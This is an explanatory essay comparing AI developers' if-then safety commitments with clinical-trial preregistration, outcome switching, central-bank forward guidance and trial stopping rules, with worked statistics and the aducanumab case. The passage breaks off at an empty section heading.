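# Scientific preregistration and central-bank forward guidance as models for AI developers' if-then commitments

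## Why organizations state decision rules in advance

A decision rule states in advance what a person or organization will do if a specified condition is met. Medical researchers write one when they decide, before a trial begins, which outcome will count as success. Central banks write one when they tell the public what would lead them to raise interest rates. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have also written them, committing not to proceed without certain protections if a model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Researchers and central bankers have much longer experience of what happens when the condition is met.

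### If-then commitments

The AI version is called an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The capability that triggers the commitment is called the *capability threshold*. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation nonprofit METR in 2023, advocates these commitments but is candid about their limits.

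The worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Someone with the right expertise could make certain of these weapons on a fairly modest budget, but few people have that expertise and fewer still would want to use it that way. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would end this scarcity. Karnofsky therefore sets a "tripwire" at the ability to coach a malicious person until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The footnotes roughly define the person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience, and a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10%. A developer whose model has this capability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the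 weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), since anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Nobody can test directly whether a model has crossed this tripwire, because the experiment would involve making and releasing weapons. Developers mostly run easier tests, which are more informative when a model fails. A model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to replace a biologist, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act once the tests suggest that the capability is near. In 2024 Karnofsky thought the best models were not close to the tripwire. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several developers announcing in 2025 that new models had set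 off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing, and applying heightened safeguards as a precaution.

If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about the future can sign the same one. Some will sign because they expect the dangerous capability soon, and real protections with it. Others think the capability will never arrive, so they expect to do little more than some testing.

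Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counts twelve in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without one. A framework need not contain an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's full sense. By METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve companies defined capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did all three, and Anthropic has since loosened its commitments. California now requires large frontier developers to write,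 publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the same kind of document from its signatories, but both leave much of the content to the developer.

### Choosing the test after seeing the result

One reason to fix a rule early is that people who already know the results choose their tests badly, often without noticing. Suppose a drug does nothing at all, and a research team measures twenty independent outcomes in the patients who took it. By convention the team calls a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. Each outcome then has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%, which leaves

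1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

as the chance of at least one false positive. So a useless drug will look useful in some respect 64% of the time. If the team then writes up the one outcome that "worked" and leaves out the other nineteen, readers see a finding that seems to carry a 5% risk of error.

*Preregistration* means making a dated record of a study's hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) bases its case for the practice on the difference between prediction, which tests a hypothesis on new observations, and postdiction, which forms a hypothesis from observations already in hand. Science needs both, but presenting postdiction as prediction does damage. According to the paper, even honest researchers find this mistake hard to avoid because of hindsight bias and other ordinary habits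 of reasoning.

Statisticians have another remedy. A team that tests twenty outcomes can lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But readers can check for this correction only if they know the team tested twenty outcomes, and a selective write-up leaves that out.

Like a drug company, an AI developer can decide which results count after seeing them. But a drug company hopes for a positive result, while a developer with a finished model hopes that its tests for dangerous capabilities come out negative. If one of several tests comes out positive, the developer can decide that this test was badly designed. It may be right, but outsiders can't tell unless it wrote down beforehand which test would count.

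### A promise its maker will later want to break

Besides the problem of hindsight, an organization can have an incentive to break a promise once others have acted on it. Suppose announcing a promise gains its maker 10, because customers sign, regulators hold off and staff stay, and keeping it later loses the maker 4. Making and keeping the promise would leave the maker 6 ahead. But once the maker has the 10 and nothing can take it back, it does better by 4 if it breaks the promise. People who foresee this will not believe the promise or act on it, so a maker that cannot bind itself gets 0 instead of 6.

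Economists call a plan *time inconsistent* if it is best when announced but its maker will later prefer to break it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The classic account, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), gives the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. A government could keep people away by refusing to pay for dams and levees. But people know that once enough houses stand there, the government will find it best to protect them, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once an invention exists, the government would do better to let everyone copy it.

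Their main application was inflation. They assumed that unemployment depends on how far actual inflation differs from what people expected:

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive constant and the natural rate is the level that prevails when nobody is surprised. A policymaker free to choose afresh each year will be tempted to create a little more inflation than people expect, because the surprise lowers unemployment. People see this coming and expect the higher inflation. The term in brackets then falls to zero, unemployment returns to its natural rate, and the country has more inflation with nothing to show for it. A policymaker bound to stable prices would have had the same unemployment. The fault, on this account, lies neither in ignorance nor in bad character: Kydland and Prescott say outright that policymakers need not be "stupid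 or evil" for discretion to fail. The argument has since travelled well beyond inflation, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* adds examples from bank regulation and taxation.

A dated public record protects well against hindsight, because anyone can check the original plan even if the researcher has forgotten it or wants to forget it. It helps less with time inconsistency, because the maker remembers the promise and still gains 4 by breaking it. To deter a breach, something must make the maker lose more than 4. That could be a legal penalty or a loss of *credibility*, the degree to which others expect the maker to follow a rule when doing so means giving something up. A maker who needs others to believe many future promises has more to lose than one focused on a single large gain.

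Kydland and Prescott concluded that rules should be simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and that institutions should make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that the US Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave almost no room for discretion. The exception for emergencies is difficult to apply. If changed circumstances make a promise unexpectedly harmful to keep, breaking it may be sensible rather than opportunistic, but outsiders may struggle to tell the difference.

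### Promises and forecasts

Central banks have worked on this problem through *forward guidance*, or statements about their likely future policy. *Calendar guidance* ties policy to a date. In January 2012, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, said it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until "late 2014". *State-contingent guidance* instead uses economic conditions, such as the 7% unemployment rate in the Bank of England's 2013 guidance.

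*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of forward guidance. *Delphic* guidance, named after the oracle, forecasts the economy and what the bank will probably do about it, without committing the bank to anything. *Odyssean* guidance is a promise, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens later. The promise matters most when interest rates have reached zero and cannot go lower. A central bank can still stimulate spending by pledging to keep rates at zero for longer than conditions will warrant. When the economy recovers, the bank will worry about inflation and want to raise rates sooner than it promised, which is the 10-and-4 problem again. Campbell and colleagues note that central bankers have only their reputation for accuracy and honesty to bind them to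 the promise.

Listeners could take "late 2014" as a promise or as a forecast, and the effect depends on which they hear. A household that hears a promise of cheap credit may borrow, while one that hears a forecast of several more bad years may save. Data from before the financial crisis suggest that professionals mostly heard forecasts. Between 1994 and 2007, when the committee signalled higher rates than markets had expected, forecasters lowered their predictions of unemployment and raised those of inflation. Under standard theory, tighter policy should do the reverse. Campbell and colleagues concluded that forecasters took the signals as news about the economy from a well-informed source.

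AI frameworks have the same ambiguity. A statement that the developer will not release a model without certain safeguards is Odyssean, meaning a commitment, while a statement that it expects to have them ready is Delphic, meaning a forecast, even if the tone is firm. Zhu coded the frameworks line by line and had to rank their commitments on a scale from "must" down to "may".

A binding rule can also leave the next step open. Crossing a *threshold* only allows an organization to consider an action, while crossing a *trigger* requires it. A central bank that promises not to consider raising rates until unemployment falls below 7% has set a threshold, and at 6.9% it may still leave rates unchanged. In 2011 Evans had proposed a stronger commitment, to begin raising rates if unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. As worded, that is a trigger, although Campbell and colleagues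 call it a threshold rule. AI developers use the word just as loosely. Karnofsky's tripwire is a trigger, but a "capability threshold" in a company's framework may be either.

### The seven parts of a decision rule

Any of these rules can be divided into seven parts. Karnofsky wrote his weapons example to be clear and didn't have to address a company's legal concerns, yet it includes most but not all of the parts.

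| Part | Question it answers | In the weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What does the maker measure? | Whether a novice with the model's help could produce and release a weapon; in practice, scores on easier tests |
| Level | How much of it counts? | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10% |
| Judge | Who decides whether the indicator has reached the level? | Open: the developer, perhaps with outside auditors |
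| Action | What must the maker then do? | Deploy and store the model only under strong protections, or not at all |
| Escape clause | When does the rule stop applying? | Optional: when a developer outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model |
| Review date | When will the maker reconsider the rule? | None |
| Duty to disclose deviations | What must the maker tell others if it departs from the rule? | None |

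A decision rule needs both an indicator and a level that triggers action. Google DeepMind once set its threshold for AI-driven research at a substantial acceleration of progress from 2020–2024 rates, giving a doubling as an example. A later version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number, although Zhu observes that the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its levels. Bengio and colleagues point out that most frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can defend its own pace of deployment while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its rivals.

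AI developers usually judge their own if-then commitments. Some frameworks involve the board or mention outside audits, but no standard external audit exists. Commitments are also hard to check when they are vague about the action to be taken. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, listed possible mitigations without specifying which ones went with which capability level, so nobody could have shown that the company had applied the wrong one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found that the commitments were generally too vague to determine whether a company had kept them. A developer that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

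An *escape clause* is a condition, written in advance, under which a rule no longer applies. It is the best available answer to the problem of emergencies because it separates excuses the rule's maker named beforehand from those it thought of later. The more often the condition holds, the less protection the clause provides. Karnofsky's version releases a developer when a rival outside the scheme is about to overtake it, which would be harmless in a field with one clear leader but could nullify the whole commitment in a close race.

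Review dates and disclosure requirements address changes to the rule itself. A *deviation* is any departure from a rule stated in advance, whether or not the maker discloses it, and a developer can avoid an open breach by rewriting the rule first. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, and the EU code calls for a review at least every twelve months and a changelog with each update. Zhu compared eight revisions with the developers' own explanations of them. Of 392 material changes, the explanations failed to identify 252 by a strict standard and 118 by a lenient one. By the strict standard, they missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Language models did much of the coding and no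 second human checked it, so the exact rates are uncertain. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it weakens or strengthens a commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would largely meet this requirement.

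## Clinical-trial registries and switched outcomes

Medicine already has something close to that marked-up copy. A clinical-trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a trial before it begins, and some registries keep every dated version of each entry. For almost twenty years, other researchers have compared these entries with the published results, so there is good evidence on how often people depart from a public plan.

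### How registration became compulsory

The US National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, mainly to help patients with serious diseases find trials of experimental drugs. Registration spread once journals required it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the best-known general medical journals, had no legal powers, but it had influence because researchers need to publish. From 2005, its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

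The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 added a legal duty to register trials and report their results, and a detailed federal rule took effect in January 2017. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), the law applies to most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, but not to the earliest safety trials in humans. Whoever is responsible for a covered trial must register it and generally submit summary results within a year of its primary completion date, with extensions in some cases. By the FDA's preliminary count, these requirements apply to fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

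A registry entry lists a trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility criteria and outcomes. The *primary outcome* is the measure that determines whether the trial succeeds, such as deaths from any cause within five years. *Secondary outcomes* are other effects that the team plans to measure. If we treat the trial plan as a decision rule, the primary outcome is the indicator, and the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance is the level.

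Researchers can update a registry entry at any time, often for good reason, and the earlier versions stay in the archive. If a team registers pain after 24 hours as its primary outcome in March and changes this to 48 hours in November, a reader can compare the two versions and see the change. But the archive doesn't show why the team made the change, or whether anyone had looked at the results by then.

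### Fewer successes after 2000

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcome afterwards, useless treatments should look useful less often. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a pattern consistent with this in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

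Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to choose their main result after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far from the 57% in the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones rather than with placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Industry involvement was very common after 2000, but it would more likely push results towards success. The supply of promising heart drugs had shrunk, but nearly all of these trials tested treatments that earlier studies had already supported. They found it harder to dismiss improvements in ordinary cardiac care, which leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute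 had also become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore claim only an association, not a cause.

Their tables give two more reasons for caution. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to prevent. And by Kaplan and Irvin's own dating, 18 of the later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov launched in 2000. These teams registered before publishing but after their trials had started, so registration cannot have fixed their outcomes from the outset. A low success rate is also fairly normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 out of 120 mega-trials. Registration may well explain part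 of the fall from 57% to 8%, but Kaplan and Irvin's study can't show how much.

### Comparing the entry with the paper

A more direct test is to compare the registry entry with the published article. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of registered and published primary outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, did this for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that leading journals published in 2008, three years after the editors' rule. Only 147 were adequately registered, meaning before the trial ended and with a clearly specified primary outcome. Another 89 had no registration, and the rest were registered too late or too vaguely.

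In 46 of the 147 adequately registered trials, the published primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes from those registered, or ranking them differently. Mathieu and colleagues could tell which result the switch favoured in 23 of the 46 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant one. Carelessness alone should produce switches in both directions, so it is hard to explain a split of 19 to 4 that way.

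Later studies have found similar rates. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) found changes in 130 of 389 trials, or 33%. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, or 27%. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that 13% of trials had registered a primary outcome too vaguely for anyone to tell whether the published one matched it. Outside assessors have the same trouble with AI developers' frameworks.

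Most of these comparisons use a single version of the registry entry, which misses any team that edits the entry to match its paper. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) examined the full version histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. For a random sample of 292, they also read the publications. In that sample, 55% of trials had changed a primary outcome after the start. Many of these changes were small, such as a new measurement time, but in 23% of trials the team had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 14% of trials, the latest entry fully matched the paper, and the earlier change was visible only in the history. Some teams had edited their primary outcomes after publishing the results.

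Of the 161 trials with a change, two disclosed it in the publication. Judging whether two descriptions of an outcome differ takes some interpretation, and the reviewers agreed only moderately when they compared registry entries with papers. Disclosure would still be rare after any plausible correction for this.

### The COMPare letters

In late 2015 a team at the University of Oxford set out to correct switched outcomes as trials were published. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They wrote to the journal about each trial that broke the reporting rules in CONSORT, a checklist for trial reports. Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, and all five were on its public list of endorsers. The version then in force required papers to report every prespecified outcome and to declare and explain any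 change to the outcomes made after the trial began.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a public protocol (the full written plan) from before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the registry entry from before that date. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any that were missing or had changed rank, along with any new outcomes the paper reported. A colleague checked the work and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours. If the paper declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

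The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 prespecified primary outcomes. They reported just over half of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy. This is far higher than the 31% in earlier research, mainly because it includes secondary and added outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome.

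| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 in print |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

Journals published 23 of the 58 letters, 18 of them in print. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average, so many people had presumably read the original papers before the letters appeared. The *New England Journal* had by far the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters, so a journal's accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that it will print corrections.

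### The case for changing an outcome

*Annals* published an unsigned critique of COMPare, arguing that prespecified outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, and a trial that runs for a decade will often need to adapt. But it doesn't answer COMPare's letters, because the project accepted any change declared in the paper, and authors had declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

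*Annals* also argued that registry entries are often vague or outdated and that the protocol is the better guide. Yet none of its five trials had a publicly available protocol dated before the trial began. The journal had described one protocol as available on request, but when the Oxford team requested it, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential. For another trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from about the same time, and a researcher with three plans can wait for the results and then cite whichever plan fits them.

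The *New England Journal* told the team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, despite its place on the list. Its editors said they lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol and registry. The journal published the protocols for most of its trials, so readers could usually do this, but it could take them up to seven hours. *JAMA* called the letters repetitive and short on detail, and said that errors in a registry were mainly a matter for the people who run it. The team put more detail into its later letters, but *JAMA* published none of those either.

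In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed twenty trial teams' replies to the published letters. The most serious defence came from the researchers behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for stubborn high blood pressure. They said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone froze the dataset for analysis or learned which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have chosen an outcome for its result, which is the danger that preregistration guards against. CONSORT still required them to declare changes made after the trial began, reasonably, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether a team changed its plan before or after seeing the results. Another team had sensibly split length of hospital stay into separate figures for survivors and for patients who died, so that a treatment with more early deaths would not appear to shorten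 stays, but its paper did not mention the change.

Others objected to the counting. COMPare treated each measurement time as a separate outcome, so one trial that tracked depression and anxiety over two years was recorded as having 21 undeclared outcomes. A reader might reasonably call that one omission. The rule guards against researchers measuring at six time points and reporting only the most flattering result, but it makes the total of 365 a poor measure of how serious the switching was. The COMPare team deliberately did not judge whether any switch had misled doctors. Its own work looks reliable, since critics with every motive to find mistakes found two errors in 756 recorded discrepancies. The team also added two outcomes to its own analysis after the fact and disclosed this in the paper.

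Eight teams of authors clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One wrote that "by rule, we have failed to be entirely transparent". Three teams apologised for not updating the registry to match their results, but doing so would have hidden the switch from anyone who read only the latest entry. Only one of the 58 misreported trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, in the *BMJ*. In the other 57 cases, the authors faced at most an awkward exchange of letters for breaking a public commitment.

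The guidelines have since become more demanding. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask authors to report and explain important changes made after a trial began, including any outcomes or analyses not prespecified. They also ask authors to say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which would have settled several of COMPare's arguments. Under SPIRIT 2025, the companion guideline for writing protocols, teams should plan how they will communicate important amendments. Journals can still choose not to enforce either guideline. Goldacre and colleagues had suggested that CONSORT list the journals that endorse its rules separately from those that apply them.

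### Missing results and unused fines

Some teams publish no outcomes. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials and found that 19% had no released results, not even a conference abstract, five years after their primary completion date. In spring 2026 the FDA said that ClinicalTrials.gov had received no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the FDA did not disclose which years this figure covered.

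*FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, puts the maximum fine at $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year of noncompliance. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance if the recipient does not act. It may impose a fine if the recipient has still not corrected the violation after thirty days. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices in thirteen years and eight formal ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026). As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* notices page showed no fine against any of the eight. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

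This restraint is deliberate. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored the formal ones. The agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. Califf, a former head of the agency, and his colleagues defend the gradual approach on the grounds that the notices work very well on the trials that receive them, and that the agency must first gather evidence that the law covers a trial. Both points may be right, but few trials receive a notice. In one day in March 2026, the agency sent informal reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not finished quality checks, over ten times the number of preliminary notices it had ever sent.

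A legal duty still seems to help. The California study found summary results in the registry for 46% of its trials, and cites 77% for trials under a federal mandate. The law may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups differ in other ways, including who runs the trials. But many sponsors evidently comply even though they have little reason to fear fines.

### What a registry needs people to check

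Some breaches are easy to find once a registry exists. A computer can compare a trial's completion date with today's date and check whether the results field is empty. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford, does this for every trial covered by the US law. It lists late sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have claimed. The editors' rule of 2005 is almost as easy to apply, since an editor only has to ask for a registration number and check its date.

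The registry preserves the evidence of a switched outcome, but somebody has to read two documents closely enough to notice that "week 4" means the fourth week of treatment in one and four weeks after treatment ended in the other. *New England Journal* editors confused these two meanings when they disputed a COMPare letter. Zhu's comparison of AI developers' revised frameworks required the same kind of reading. Volunteers can do this for a while, but the Oxford team, which had hoped to continue past its first six weeks, gave up because the work was so heavy and the journals were rejecting most of the letters.

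Journals are much better placed than outsiders to check for switched outcomes. An editor who suspects a discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it, while an outsider must be certain before accusing anyone. The editor can also refuse to publish the paper until they do, just as journals got researchers to register their trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

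## Stopping rules in clinical trials and the aducanumab reversal

A *stopping rule* commits researchers to end a trial early if the interim results reach a stated level, whereas a registered primary outcome commits them to an analysis once the trial is over. Stopping rules are closer to an AI developer's trigger than any other rule scientists write in advance, because following one can mean abandoning years of work. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after an interim analysis of this kind. Seven months later it announced that it would seek approval for the drug anyway.

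### Why repeated looks need a rule

Researchers have good reasons to look at results early. If a drug works, patients on placebo should get it, and if it does harm, nobody should keep taking it. But every look adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a team tests the data after each fifth of the patients, declaring success the first time a result is significant at the 5% level. The false-positive rate is then about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each includes all the earlier data. Even two looks raise the rate above 8%, and four raise it above 11%, according to simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*.

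The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall rate stays at 5%. Statisticians express the strength of a result by dividing the difference between the groups by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone typically produces. In a trial with a single analysis, a result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The O'Brien-Fleming method sets a much higher bar early on and lowers it as data accumulate. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, the bar is a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. For five evenly spaced looks, this gives

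boundary = 2.04 / √(share of the data collected)

| Look | Share of data | Boundary, in standard errors | Significance level at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A drug that is 2.5 standard errors ahead at the second look would easily pass an ordinary test, but under these boundaries the trial continues. If the drug is still 2.5 ahead at the fourth look, the trial stops and the drug succeeds. Pocock's alternative uses the same boundary, about 2.41, at every look. That makes early success easier, but a trial that finishes at 2.2 fails under Pocock's rule and succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's.

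This protection requires few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a French trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care. Planning three analyses under O'Brien-Fleming stopping rules instead of one raised the required number of patients from 546 to 560.

### Stopping for futility

A *futility rule* ends a trial that is unlikely to succeed, which spares patients a useless treatment and saves money. Many such rules use *conditional power*, the probability that the final analysis will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come:

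conditional power = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

Here z is the current result in standard errors, t is the share of the data collected, and θ is the average result of a full trial if the assumed effect were real. Φ converts the answer into a probability using the normal curve.

Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit its designers hoped for, and halfway through, the drug is 1.25 standard errors ahead. If the second half goes like the first, θ is 1.77 and the trial has a 39% chance of success. If patients in the second half benefit as much as the designers hoped, the chance is 78%. If they don't benefit, it is 6%. The halfway data are the same in all three cases, so a futility rule has to specify the assumption about the second half as well as the cut-off.

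The cut-off also determines how far ahead a drug must be for its trial to continue. At the halfway point, a rule that stops a trial below 20% conditional power on the current trend would stop it for any drug less than about 0.97 standard errors ahead. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, the biostatistician Emerson (2022) prefers a design that stops at the halfway point only if conditional power is below 1.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.32 standard errors.

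Futility rules are often nonbinding, meaning that crossing the futility threshold doesn't automatically stop the trial. If the designers set the criterion for success without assuming that the trial would stop for futility, the team can continue past the threshold without raising the false-positive rate.

### Who sees the results

People who want a drug to succeed should not be the ones reviewing its interim data, so large trials often have a *data monitoring committee* of independent clinicians and at least one statistician. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members should have no continuing financial ties to the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) beyond their pay for this work. People with strong known views on the treatment are usually unsuitable as well. US regulations require a committee only for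 certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

The data monitoring committee meets in two parts. In the open session, the sponsor can attend and discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality. In the closed session, an independent statistician shows the committee how the treatment groups compare. The sponsor doesn't see this comparison, even with the groups labelled only A and B. A sponsor that knew its drug was doing worse than the control might recruit different patients or change the analysis, perhaps unintentionally. Keeping the sponsor blind also lets it amend the trial for legitimate reasons, such as news from another study, without anyone suspecting that it acted on the interim results.

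After the closed session, the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, most often continue. If it recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor makes the final decision on whether to stop. Drug companies thus keep the power to act but let the committee interpret the evidence, which most AI developers do themselves.

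### The March 2019 halt

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identically designed trials, Study 301 (ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE). Each trial compared a high dose, a low dose and a placebo over 78 weeks in people with early Alzheimer's. The primary outcome was the change in a dementia score, the sum of ratings from 0 to 3 in six areas such as memory and personal care, where higher scores mean greater impairment.

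The decision memo by Dunn (2021), who led the FDA's neuroscience office, sets out the futility rule. An independent committee would examine the data once about half the patients could have completed 78 weeks. It would consider the trials futile if conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials. To project the remaining results, the statisticians would pool the two trials and assume future patients would respond like those in the pooled data. The plan, which Biogen finalized in September 2018, also allowed the committee to consider other data.

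The analysis used data up to December 26, 2018, and met the criterion. On March 21, 2019, Biogen announced that it was ending both trials, and patients received no more doses. But by then the trials had produced twelve more weeks of results. Biogen then analysed everything collected up to March 20, using the primary method in its original plan.

| | Study 301 | Study 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the analysis | 1,647 | 1,638 |
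| Share with time to finish by December 2018 | 57% | 49% |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.56 points | 1.74 points |
| Low dose compared with placebo | 0.18 less worsening (p = 0.23) | 0.26 less worsening (p = 0.09) |
| High dose compared with placebo | 0.03 more worsening (p = 0.83) | 0.39 less worsening (p = 0.012) |

In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo. In Study 301, the high dose did nothing.

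### From reversal to withdrawal

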